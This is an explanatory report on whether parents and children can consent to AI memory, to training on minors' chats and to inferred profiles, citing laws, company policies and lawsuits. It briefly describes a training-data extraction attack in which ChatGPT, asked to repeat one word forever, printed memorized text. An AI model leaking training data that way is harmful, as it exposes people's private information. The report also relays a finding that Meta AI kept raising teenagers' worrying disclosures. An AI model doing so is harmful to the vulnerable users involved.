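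The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. The Act would turn off AI companions for minors by default and require large platforms to show that their services are safe before launching them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Platforms would have to submit compliance plans and submit any new product or service to an independent auditor, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The Commission could then order changes, and fines could reach 6 percent of a company's global annual revenue. If the auditor checked only whether a product met the written requirements, its role would be narrower than that of a review board, which can decide that a study is not worth its risks.

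The proposed KIDS Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and the Commission has been collecting feedback on it. Parliament had already called, in a non-binding resolution, for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions that pose risks to minors, unless a parent agrees. The Act's safety requirements are aimed at very large platforms, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a start-up could still release a companion app for teenagers without having an independent auditor examine it first.

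## Can parents and children consent to what an AI remembers?

A parent who allows an AI service to remember conversations consents before the child has said anything for it to store. The value of that consent depends on what the service keeps and whether anyone can delete it later.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so each time a child sends a message, the service assembles the model's input from the company's instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and whatever its memory system adds from earlier conversations. The service can't include years of chats in full because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

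A service saves a fact when a user asks it to remember something or when its software picks out a useful detail. To search old chats, it commonly converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new message, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. A question about sleeping badly can then bring back a conversation about shouting downstairs, even if the two have no words in common. Services also use a model to condense many chats into a running summary of the user, which it revises as new chats come in. One sentence of the summary may draw on a dozen conversations and may include traits the user never stated.

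ChatGPT uses all of these. The table follows the help page OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, although the controls vary by plan and region.

| What ChatGPT uses | What the user can see or change | What stays after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user can read it and delete it. | A saved memory made from it may stay. |
| Saved memories | The user can read and delete them, or tell ChatGPT to forget one. | The original chat stays. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. |
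| Past chats | The user can delete a chat or turn the feature off. Links under a reply show some of the chats behind it. | If the user turns the feature off, OpenAI schedules the information it drew from the chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats stay. |
| Automatic summary | The user can read, correct or delete it, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. | The chats behind it stay, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user turns memory back on. |

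To remove a single fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any other copy in the summary, archived chats, files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the information at its source. A 12-year-old who chose it could reasonably think the information was gone.

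Other companies' deletion controls have gaps too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps chats that human reviewers have already examined, even if the user deletes them, though it disconnects them from the user's account. Meta warns that its assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently.

### Who controls memory on a minor's account

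OpenAI lets a parent decide whether ChatGPT's memory is on for a teenager if their accounts are linked. Since August 2026, the company has placed users whose stated or software-estimated age is 13 to 17 in a version of ChatGPT described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A linked parent controls the memory setting, which is on by default except in some regions, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The teenager can see the setting but can't change it. Linking is optional, and teenagers without a linked parent control the setting themselves.

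A 15-year-old whose mother has left ChatGPT's memory on can't turn it off herself. She can unlink her account from her mother's, but OpenAI will notify her mother, who will also stop receiving safety notifications. In research that offers the child no direct benefit, either the parent or the child can refuse. OpenAI could come close to that rule by letting either of them turn memory off and requiring both to agree to turn it on.

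New teenage users see an introduction to the service's tools and settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The launch announcement describes study tools and break reminders at length but doesn't mention memory, so a teenager could easily start chatting without thinking about what the service might remember.

Google makes more of these decisions itself, based on age. A parent has to turn on its Gemini assistant for a child under 13, and Google does not offer these children the Keep Activity setting, which saves chats to a user's account. Users under 18 also cannot use the feature for saving facts about themselves, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The same age limit applies to Personal Intelligence, which searches a user's email, photos and other apps for insights about the user and what Google calls "people in your world". Neither parents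 nor children can override these limits, so they work a little like a review board's refusal. But Google alone sets the limits and can lift them, and it says the one on saved facts applies "for now".

Google also asks parents to tell younger children not to share family information with Gemini or use it to discuss personal problems and secrets, though a child who is upset may not follow that advice.

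Meta's assistant can save details on request or automatically. When it does, "Memory updated" appears after the message, and the user can tap those words to see the list of saved details. The notice appears while a teenager still remembers what she said, but she may not realize that the assistant can also use the detail in chats on her other accounts if she has connected them. Meta's help pages on memory include no separate rule for teenagers.

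Meta's parental controls mostly concern the chats themselves. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. In April 2026, according to Mediaweek's *Meta gives parents AI conversation insights for Teen Accounts*, the company said that supervising parents in five countries would soon see the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. That list would not show what the assistant had saved a year ago. Meta brought supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

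An adult usually manages an AI toy's account, while the child talks to the toy. Curio's app recorded the play sessions that Dangol and colleagues studied, but the children could not see that record in the toy. A plush toy has no screen to display "Memory updated", so even if a parent has consented under COPPA, a six-year-old may learn what the toy has kept only when the toy repeats it.

### A 12-year-old and her parents' quarrels

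Suppose a 12-year-old American girl uses a hypothetical math tutor with a memory like ChatGPT's. Gemini would probably have no saved chats from a user her age to draw on. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for linked teen accounts, though a child can get around that with a false birth date.

Suppose a father signs his daughter up for an AI tutor. The company tells him that the tutor remembers conversations to personalize lessons, and he gives verifiable consent. COPPA requires only one parent's consent, so nobody asks her mother or is required to ask the girl.

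In November she gets stuck on fractions and types that she can't concentrate because her parents shout at each other about money every night. The service saves the note "Parents argue about money. Hard to study at home." Her father agreed to storage in general, but not to this note. The girl chose to tell the tutor, but she hasn't assented to the note because nobody explained that the tutor would keep what she said. There was also no prior independent review, in which a board might have asked why a math tutor needed notes about her parents' marriage. Her father's permission satisfies COPPA, but he might have refused if the company had told him it would store his daughter's account of his arguments with his wife.

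By April her parents are getting along again. She asks the tutor to help her plan a project while her father sits next to her, and it suggests working at the library in case her parents are arguing. She types that she doesn't want to talk about that. The tutor drops the subject, but the company keeps the note, so her dissent has been only partly respected. She also has no right of her own to withdraw the information. COPPA lets a parent order its deletion, so she would have to ask her father to have a note about his own quarrels deleted, and he could ask to read it first.

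When she turns 13, the company can keep using the note and adding to it under the permission her father gave when she was 12. COPPA's retention limit arguably still applies to the old note, since the company collected that information before she turned 13, but not to her new messages. Her own assent is still missing, which is harder to excuse now that she could probably understand a good explanation.

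At 18 she should be able to give or refuse her own consent. Suppose the company follows the procedure in OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. It notifies her about a week in advance and sends a reminder. Her father then loses control of her settings and she gains it, but settings unrelated to teen protections stay as they were, so memory remains on if it was on before. She can now delete the note if she remembers that it exists, but the company does not ask whether it may keep what it stored during her childhood. Re-consent would add this question. The company could show her the stored memories in the message it already sends, and delete them unless she chose to keep them.

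Her mother is also in this record, and nobody ever asked for her consent. A similar problem arose in research around 2000, when a father complained that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent his adult daughter a survey that asked about his health, including whether he had suffered from depression. Federal officials concluded that the university's review board should have considered whether he was a research subject too. The tutor didn't ask about the marriage, but the company still received private information about two adults.

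Because COPPA treats the girl's remarks about her mother as the girl's own information, her father can agree to their storage and later ask to see them. If the parents separate, he could use the remarks in a custody dispute. The mother has good reason to object, but requiring her consent before the girl could mention her would be worse, since a child who is frightened of a parent needs to be able to say so. Limiting what the company may keep and who can obtain it would protect both mother and daughter better.

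### What children would lose without memory

Some advocates would rather turn memory off for teenagers. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called memory one of "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT in an interview for Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. He argues that a chatbot that remembers less is less likely to form a relationship with the user. Engadget recommends that parents turn memory off, and cites a Drexel University study in which personalization and memory made it harder for young people to detach from a chatbot that felt like a real relationship.

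Memory can also make a bad period last longer. In its assessment of Meta AI, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the assistant's memory focused on the most worrying things teenagers had said, such as extreme weight-loss goals, and that the assistant brought them up repeatedly. Meta says that its assistant can't save unsafe details. If the finding still holds, that filter misses some of the details that are most important to block.

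Still, memory has benefits that a child would notice. An AI tutor that remembers a boy confuses numerators and denominators can start there instead of testing him again. A chatbot that remembers his father has died won't offer to help him make a Father's Day card. If the chatbot had no memory, he would have to explain the death again each time it mattered.

The tutor can help while storing very little personal information. It can keep a list of topics and mistakes without keeping the conversations they came from, and a parent can understand such a list before agreeing to it. But knowing about the father's death helps only if the service stores something private.

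Noticing distress over time, as the experts in Yu and colleagues' study did, requires the most sensitive record. According to Engadget, OpenAI has trained reviewers look at serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before it alerts a linked parent, and it aims to send the alert within an hour. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google had no equivalent in November 2026 but appeared to be building one. Such alerts can fail. In a ChatGPT test mentioned in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations, although four accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

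OpenAI says that turning memory off does not stop its limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, so a family can refuse personalized memory and still get this protection. As in component analysis, each use needs its own justification. The possibility of identifying that a child is suicidal can justify a restricted safety record, but it can't justify letting a math tutor bring up a girl's parents. However, neither the child nor the parent can refuse the safety use through the memory settings. That may be right for a child in danger, but the company should tell both the child and the parent.

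### Asking again

A researcher who wants to add a blood draw to a study has to go back to the review board, and usually to the family. Under COPPA's weaker version of this rule, a company must get new consent if it materially changes how it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. But if a girl who has been asking an AI about fractions starts talking about her parents' marriage, the company is still storing conversations as before, so it doesn't have to ask again, even though her father would probably think the situation had changed a great deal.

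Parents agree to some conversations without knowing what their child will say. A father who sends his daughter to a school counselor can't predict what she will talk about, but few people think his permission is worthless. He can rely on the counselor's professional duties, which limit what the counselor may do with anything she says. An AI company's duties are much weaker, so more depends on what the family agreed to.

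One proposed answer is dynamic consent, in which people make separate choices about different uses of their data and can change them over time. The idea comes from biobanks, which store blood and tissue for years for use in studies nobody had planned when the samples were donated. Jane Kaye and colleagues described it in a 2015 article in the *European Journal of Human Genetics*. Donors use a website to see how researchers want to use their samples and to allow or refuse each use, instead of signing one broad form.

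Writers on pediatric medicine have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that record children's emergency treatment, where parents can hardly weigh a consent form while doctors are trying to save their child. It suggests that the hospital contact the family within 48 hours and ask separately about using the recording to review the child's care, to train staff and to develop algorithms. The most restrictive settings would apply until the family answers. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* (Anand and Sinha, 2026) recommends letting families adjust their permissions over time and asking them again when a software update changes the risks. Neither paper tests whether families would use these choices.

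A delay like the one De Masi and colleagues suggest could help the girl with the math tutor. The service could hold her remark about her parents only for that session and ask her the next day, when she was calmer, whether she wanted it to remember. If she didn't answer, it would delete the remark. She would then be deciding about words she had already typed, which is much easier than deciding in September about everything she might say that year.

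The obvious drawback is the number of questions. If the tutor asked after every session and she used it five times a week, she would face about 200 prompts in a 40-week school year. She would soon tap whichever button made them go away. A company that wanted more data could also word the question so that "yes" sounded friendlier, or keep asking until she agreed.

Asking her parents is harder still, because a message such as "May we remember what your daughter told us about your arguments?" would disclose what she might want to keep private. Parents can therefore give repeated permission for kinds of information, such as schoolwork or family life, but they can't approve individual memories unless the company shows them what the child said. Whether they should see it is a separate question, and the answer may differ for a teenager.

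Kristin Solum Steinsbekk and colleagues raised a broader objection to dynamic consent in 2013. They argued that it risks shifting the ethical review of research onto individual donors, and they preferred broad consent backed by a competent ethics committee. The risk is greater with children. A girl can say whether she wants the tutor to mention her parents again, but she can't inspect the company's security or judge whether the company has a good reason to keep the note for six years. Somebody else has to settle those questions before she sees a prompt, through independent review or a legal limit on memory.

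A workable version would probably ask less often and store less by default. A parent could allow the tutor to remember schoolwork, and the child could turn that off. The service would forget everything else unless the parent had allowed that kind of memory and the child chose to save it. Once or twice a year, it could show the child what it had stored and ask whether to keep it. Software would still have to sort the messages and would sometimes misclassify them. The girl's message in November was about both fractions and her parents, so a system that filed the whole message under schoolwork would also keep what she said about her parents.

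## Can they consent to training models on children's conversations?

Training a model on children's conversations is similar to doing research on leftover newborn blood samples, because both put something collected for the child's own benefit to a second use. In the United States, a nurse pricks a baby's heel within a day or two of birth and dries a few drops of blood on a card. A state laboratory tests the blood for rare conditions, some of which kill or disable children unless doctors treat them early. The tests rarely use all the blood, and several states have kept the leftover spots for years and let researchers study them.

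### What happened to the blood spots

Texas began storing leftover blood spots from newborn screening in 2002 without asking parents. Five parents sued in 2009, and the state settled that December by agreeing to destroy more than five million spots. Reporters then found that Texas had sent about 800 samples to a military laboratory for a DNA database. Lawmakers let parents opt out in 2009, and two years later they required a parent's written permission before the state could keep a spot long-term for research.

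In Michigan, officials began asking parents in 2010 before releasing new blood spots to researchers, but they still held millions of older ones and could keep a spot for up to 100 years. Four parents sued in 2018. The state agreed in 2022 to destroy about three million spots, and a federal judge ruled that much of the storage was unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2025, finding that the state had not violated the constitutional rights of the parents or the children.

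The parents complained mainly that nobody had asked them, not that the research had injured their children. In a survey published in 2010, Beth Tarini and colleagues found that 76 percent of American parents would be willing to let researchers use their newborn's blood if the researchers asked permission, but only 28 percent would be willing if they did not. Parents may be less generous toward a company's product than toward medical research, but some who object to training by default would probably agree if asked.

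### Permission for studies nobody has planned

Researchers who store samples often ask for broad consent, which is agreement to future studies that nobody has designed yet. The Common Rule allows this for identifiable data and samples, and a parent can agree on a child's behalf. Researchers must describe the kinds of research they may do and how long they may keep the material. If a parent refuses, a review board cannot later waive consent for its use. However, the federal rules generally stop applying once researchers can no longer readily tell whose sample they have.

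The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which interprets these rules, says researchers must get consent from a participant who has come of age even if they are only continuing to analyze her identifiable samples or data. A review board can waive this requirement if the research is minimal-risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise, for instance because the researchers have lost touch with hundreds of families. An AI company would struggle to argue that it could not practicably ask a user who logs in every day.

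### Children's data in medical AI

Medical researchers face a similar question when they train algorithms on children's records. *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called ACCEPT-AI. In one example, a hospital wants to build an algorithm that assesses malformed blood vessels in the face, using photographs in which the children are recognizable. The researchers should tell each family whether it can have a child's pictures removed later. If they won't be able to remove pictures already used to train the algorithm, they should say so at enrollment.

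ACCEPT-AI also asks researchers to use children's data only where the technology meets a need children have. It asks them to explain the project in a way that suits each child's development, record who gave permission, and consider the possibility of abuse before releasing a child's data to a parent. The framework does not call for renewed consent when a child reaches adulthood. It is only a proposal, and Muralidharan and colleagues had not yet put it through a formal process for reaching expert agreement.

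Later work has focused on whether hospitals are ready to use these tools. Sezgin and Boch (2026), in *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, offer hospitals a checklist and mention PEARL-AI, another framework for using AI fairly and safely with children. They note that when developers train a model on old records without names, the usual safeguards are institutional review, data-use agreements and privacy law. Developers of medical AI therefore don't always ask families for consent either, but someone else usually reviews their plans.

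There is a good reason to include children's data in training, because algorithms trained only on adults' data can misjudge a child's body, and a chatbot trained that way might misread how a 13-year-old hints at self-harm. The National Commission allowed research on children for much the same reason. Sezgin and Boch cite a review which found that only 19 percent of cleared pediatric AI devices had used children's data in training.

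That argument is much weaker for training a general-purpose model on every homework question. Under ACCEPT-AI, the company would have to identify how the training benefits children, and general product improvement would be a weak justification.

### What a model keeps

To train a language model, a company has it predict each word, or piece of a word, in a text from the ones before. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word slightly more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A company can also use chats to teach a model which replies people prefer, for example by having reviewers compare two answers to the same question and then adjusting the weights to favor the one they prefer.

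If the company uses the 12-year-old's message about her parents' quarrels in the first kind of training, the message changes a great many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and each later adjustment starts from those changed weights. The company therefore can't simply find her message in the model and delete it, or subtract its effect afterwards.

A conversation used in training usually has only a very slight effect on how the model writes. But models also memorize some training passages and can reproduce them word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One contained a person's name, email address and phone number, which had appeared in only one document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to print text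 from its training data, and they recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

Larger models memorize more of their training data, and they are more likely to memorize text that appears many times. A model is therefore unlikely to repeat a single remark about fractions. The risk is greater for a phone number or an unusual story that a child repeats word for word every week. Developers can remove names and duplicates before training, but a filter that catches phone numbers may miss identifying details such as "my dad runs the only bakery in town."

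Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, which can be very expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data in advance and training a separate part of the system on each portion, so that they need to retrain only the part that used the removed data. This approach is hard to combine with the way companies build their best chatbots.

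Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but the information may still be there. In a 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning and found that some methods left an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge intact. The figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, which is a routine way to make models cheaper to run. A company could honestly tell a mother that its chatbot no longer repeats her son's story without knowing whether the model still contains it.

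Deleting the transcript still helps, because it keeps the child's words out of the next model the company trains on its stored chats. It helps less if the company builds that model on top of the old one or trains it on the old model's answers.

Research participants also face limits on withdrawal. A girl who leaves the asthma trial can't remove her results from an average that the researchers have already published, but nobody can extract her name and phone number from that average. Under ACCEPT-AI, someone would also have told her about the limit before she joined.

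### Which companies train on minors' chats by default?

OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations by default, including those with teenagers, but the parental controls it introduced in September 2025 let a parent with a linked account opt a teenager out.

Other companies have chosen differently. According to Stanford's account of the 2025 study by King and colleagues, Google had said it would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Microsoft said it collected data from users under 18 but did not build language models with it. Anthropic barred anyone under 18 from opening an account but did not check ages. Google also said in 2025 that it would not train on the chats of children under 13 who used Gemini through a parent's account.

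Jones (2026) notes in the opinion article *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that Character.AI trains on users' interactions and acknowledges that the data may include personal information. Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat, so the main problem for teenagers is what they wrote before the change.

None of these policies protects a teenager who has entered a false birth date, unless the company's software detects it. Children's information also gets into training data through adults. A German court accepted that Meta's AI training inevitably captures some of this information when adults share posts about children, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In such cases the child has never used the service, so no one had a chance to ask for the child's assent.

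### Does the FTC's rule cover a company's own training?

Where COPPA applies, a company needs a parent's consent to train on a child's chats. It is less clear whether the company must ask about training separately. The separate consent that the Federal Trade Commission introduced in 2025 applies when a company discloses children's information to third parties to train AI. The agency dropped a proposed clause that would have barred companies from denying access to a child whose parent refuses, because it considered this already forbidden. A parent can therefore refuse the disclosure without the child losing access to the service.

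The requirement does not seem to cover a company that trains its own model. The rule defines disclosure as releasing information to someone else in identifiable form, and a company that runs both the chatbot and the training does not release the information to anyone else. One consent can cover both the chatbot and the training if the company's notice to the parent mentions training from the start.

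Oddly, a small toy company that rents a language model needs separate consent from parents before the model's developer can train on their children's words. A large company that makes both the toy and the model doesn't need that separate consent, even though training could change the weights in the same way. Sharing data does add another organization that could leak or misuse it, so the FTC had a reason to treat disclosure more strictly, but that reason has little to do with training.

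The words "in identifiable form" leave another gap. A company that removes names before sending chats to an outside developer could argue that it has disclosed nothing. A regulator might disagree if the chats still contain details that could identify a child, such as a mention of the only bakery in town.

The law-firm blog Data Protection Report identifies three further questions that the FTC left open: whether the consent requirement applies to training on data collected before the amendments took effect, what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent after training, and how the duty to delete data applies to training sets. If deletion covers only the transcript, a parent can exercise every right in COPPA without changing the model.

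### Alexa and orders to destroy models

In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of violating COPPA through its Alexa voice assistant. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and for a time it kept written transcripts even after such requests. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults.

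Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law."

Amazon settled the case, so no judge ruled on the FTC's argument. The complaint was mainly about Amazon keeping recordings too long and ignoring parents' requests. The case did not establish that a company needs a separate agreement before it trains on a child's voice, and the settlement did not make Amazon destroy the speech models it already had.

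The FTC has required other companies to destroy models built with users' data. In 2021, it ordered the photo app Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models built with users' pictures. In 2022, as Jones describes, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models or algorithms built with data Kurbo had collected from children under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo, a weight-loss program for children, had collected the data without proper parental permission.

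These orders avoid the problem of unlearning. The agency doesn't have to show that a model memorized a particular child's weight or face, because the company loses whatever it built with data it should not have had. The orders also give companies a reason to get parents' permission first, since a company that only has to delete the transcripts after training can keep most of what it gained by ignoring parents.

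Destroying the model is an easier remedy to apply to a children's diet app than to a large chatbot, which may have been trained on millions of adults' conversations and vast numbers of books and websites. Destroying the chatbot would penalize the company and take the service away from people who did nothing wrong. A regulator could instead set a deadline for the company to train a replacement without the children's chats. That would still be expensive, but people could keep using the chatbot in the meantime.

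### *Doe v. OpenAI*

On October 13, 2026, a mother identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in federal court in California on behalf of her two children in Hawaii, who are 12 and 16. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave it data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes the complaint. No court has ruled on it, and OpenAI had not filed a response when that article appeared.

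OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 and require parental permission for users under 18, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say that a girl began using ChatGPT in February 2026 to ask about dinner and homework. They say she later uploaded selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age, while her brother wanted help with schoolwork and relationships. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI built a profile of each child and trained its models on what the children had shared, without ever contacting a parent.

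The plaintiffs argue that the terms are void, meaning that the contract never existed. Contracts with minors are usually only voidable, which means that they stand until the child cancels them. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI could not rely on the terms for permission to use any of these children's data, or on the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. The plaintiffs cite section 6701 of California's Family Code, which prevents minors from delegating a power or making contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control. They also cite section 1568.5 of the Civil Code, under which a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent.

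The argument about section 1568.5 is easy to follow. If a 12-year-old clicks "Continue" under a sentence saying that her mother agrees, the company still doesn't know whether her mother agrees. Section 6701 is harder to apply, because the court would have to treat a chat as property outside the child's control, or the acceptance of terms as a delegation of power. Facebook has already defeated a similar argument from teenagers who had given it permission to show their names and pictures beside advertisements. They claimed that the permission was void under section 6701, but a federal judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015.

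The plaintiffs want an equity stake in OpenAI or its cash value, which they would divide according to how much text each child contributed. They compare the company to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and should owe the value of the wine. They value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Even if all of that value came from training text, a child who wrote one billionth of the text would be entitled to only about $1,000.

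The relief that Bot Mutiny lists does not include destroying or retraining any model. A family could therefore win the case while the model stayed as it was, and the children would be paid but unable to withdraw.

Eight states sued OpenAI the next day, mostly for allegedly misleading the public about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. OpenAI disputes the allegations and has pointed to the protections in its teen version of ChatGPT.

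### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its most valuable assets included its models and its users' chats. Character.AI selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder for the platform. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the opening bid on the condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

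Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale contract signed in November required a court order transferring chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties." Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and its treatment of minors expired when the sale closed. The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that.

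Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale of Character AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The buyer would not have had to honor users' requests to delete their data. The Illinois Attorney General pointed out that the buyer could also have passed the data to a new owner without telling users or the court.

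Smirks and Pangs won the auction, Character.AI announced on December 2, and its bid was valued at over $32 million. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. It denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the information was moving so that users could keep their characters and chat histories. That is a fair reason for adults who still use the service, since many would be upset to lose years of conversations. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals, and the hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

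A federal official appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman in November, so the court will have some independent advice. In a bankruptcy, an ombudsman can tell the judge how a sale would affect customers' privacy and suggest alternatives. This is closer to a review board than anything Character.AI's users had when they signed up, but it comes years after they wrote the chats.

### Users who have turned 18

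Suppose a girl joined Character.AI at 15 in January 2023 and told one of its characters about her eating disorder. She turned 18 in January 2026. The company promised to leave out the accounts of "under-18 users." That most naturally means people who are under 18 now, so her account would go to the buyer, including everything she wrote at 15. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and everyone who joined that month at 14 or older is now an adult.

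The states asked for more, arguing in a filing quoted by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that state law bars the sale of users' chats "created when they were minors." The company could apply that standard by comparing the date of each message with the user's date of birth. Neither standard would protect a user who lied about her age, such as a 13-year-old who said she was 18.

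Federal guidance on research would require researchers to get the girl's own consent before they kept studying her identifiable data, unless a review board waived the requirement. Character.AI could do something similar at little cost. Before the sale closes, it could ask each adult who joined as a minor whether to transfer their old chats, and withhold the chats of anyone who didn't answer. Some people would miss the message and lose conversations they wanted, so the company would need to give them time to retrieve a copy, though the planned closing date of December 31 leaves little time for that.

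The December statement also doesn't explain what will happen to the under-18 accounts excluded from the sale. Excluding them protects those teenagers from the buyer, but the old company will still have their chats until it deletes them or a court tells it what to do with them.

The sale includes the company's models, and the company announced no exception for those trained on minors' chats. According to Jones, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it, citing the orders against Everalbum and WW. Kentucky's attorney general has separately alleged that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The law firm FKKS quotes the state's accusation that Character.AI was "retroactively repurposing user data." Nobody has yet proved these claims in court.

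It may be possible to find out what the models were trained on. Jones reports that Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. An independent reviewer could use those records to identify the models trained on minors' chats. If the records showed that only some were, the judge could exclude those models or require the buyer to replace them.

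A judge may hesitate to exclude the main models without a finding that the company broke the law, because the platform would be worth much less without them and creditors would lose money. If the models go to a new owner, the girle who joined at 15 can ask it to delete her conversations. The new owner could refuse under the terms that the states challenged in November. Even if it agreed, the model would still have learned from her conversations.

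## Can they consent to profiles inferred from a child's conversations?

A company can delete a girl's chats and still keep what it concluded from them. Suppose she asked a chatbot for low-calorie lunches, said she was too tired for soccer practice, and asked what other 14-year-olds weigh. The company might record that she probably has an eating disorder. She never said so, and it may not be true. Her parents agreed, at most, to let the company store and use what she typed.

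### From messages to a profile

A system copies some of a profile directly from the conversation, as when a boy writes that he is 12, and infers the rest. Language models learn in training which details tend to go together, so they can use what a user says to estimate what he hasn't said. In an example from a 2024 paper by Robin Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning right that is common in Melbourne, and the model names the city.

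A company can get guesses like this by asking a model for them. To find Reddit posts by teenagers for their study of companion chatbots, Namvarpour and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model a few paragraphs of instructions. A stated age, a mention of high school or a parent's control over the writer counted as a strong clue. Homework, prom and bullying counted for less, and slang for very little. They told the model to answer "teenager" if it found one direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues that clearly fitted teenage life. Anyone who can write those instructions can write similar ones for depression, religion or money trouble at home. The researchers treated the answer as a screening label, not a verified fact, but a company that saves such a label to a user's account may treat it as fact.

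Companies can also train a separate program on examples that people have labeled. The program typically gives each user a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger a response. An AI tutor might use shorter sentences for a boy who seems to read below his grade level. An advertising system might infer that he likes running shoes, a safety system might flag that he may hurt himself, and an age check might estimate that he is under 18.

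The same inference can serve several of these purposes. A company could use a record of a girl's moods to notice a crisis, or to show advertisers when she is most likely to buy something to cheer herself up. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads for them in most countries. Meta says it leaves out topics such as health and religion, and targets teenagers' ads only by age and location.

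### How good are the guesses?

A model can infer personal traits from people's conversations even after messages stating those traits are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a filter flagged for stating the user's age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked a freely available model to infer country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its F1 scores, which combine how many cases a system finds with how often it is right and equal 1 for a perfect result, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5 percent of a user's history contained most of the information needed to infer country and gender.

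The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male and people who wrote fluent English as American, so it misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as foreigners. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The model was already more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but a 13-year-old girl who writes code might still be misclassified as male.

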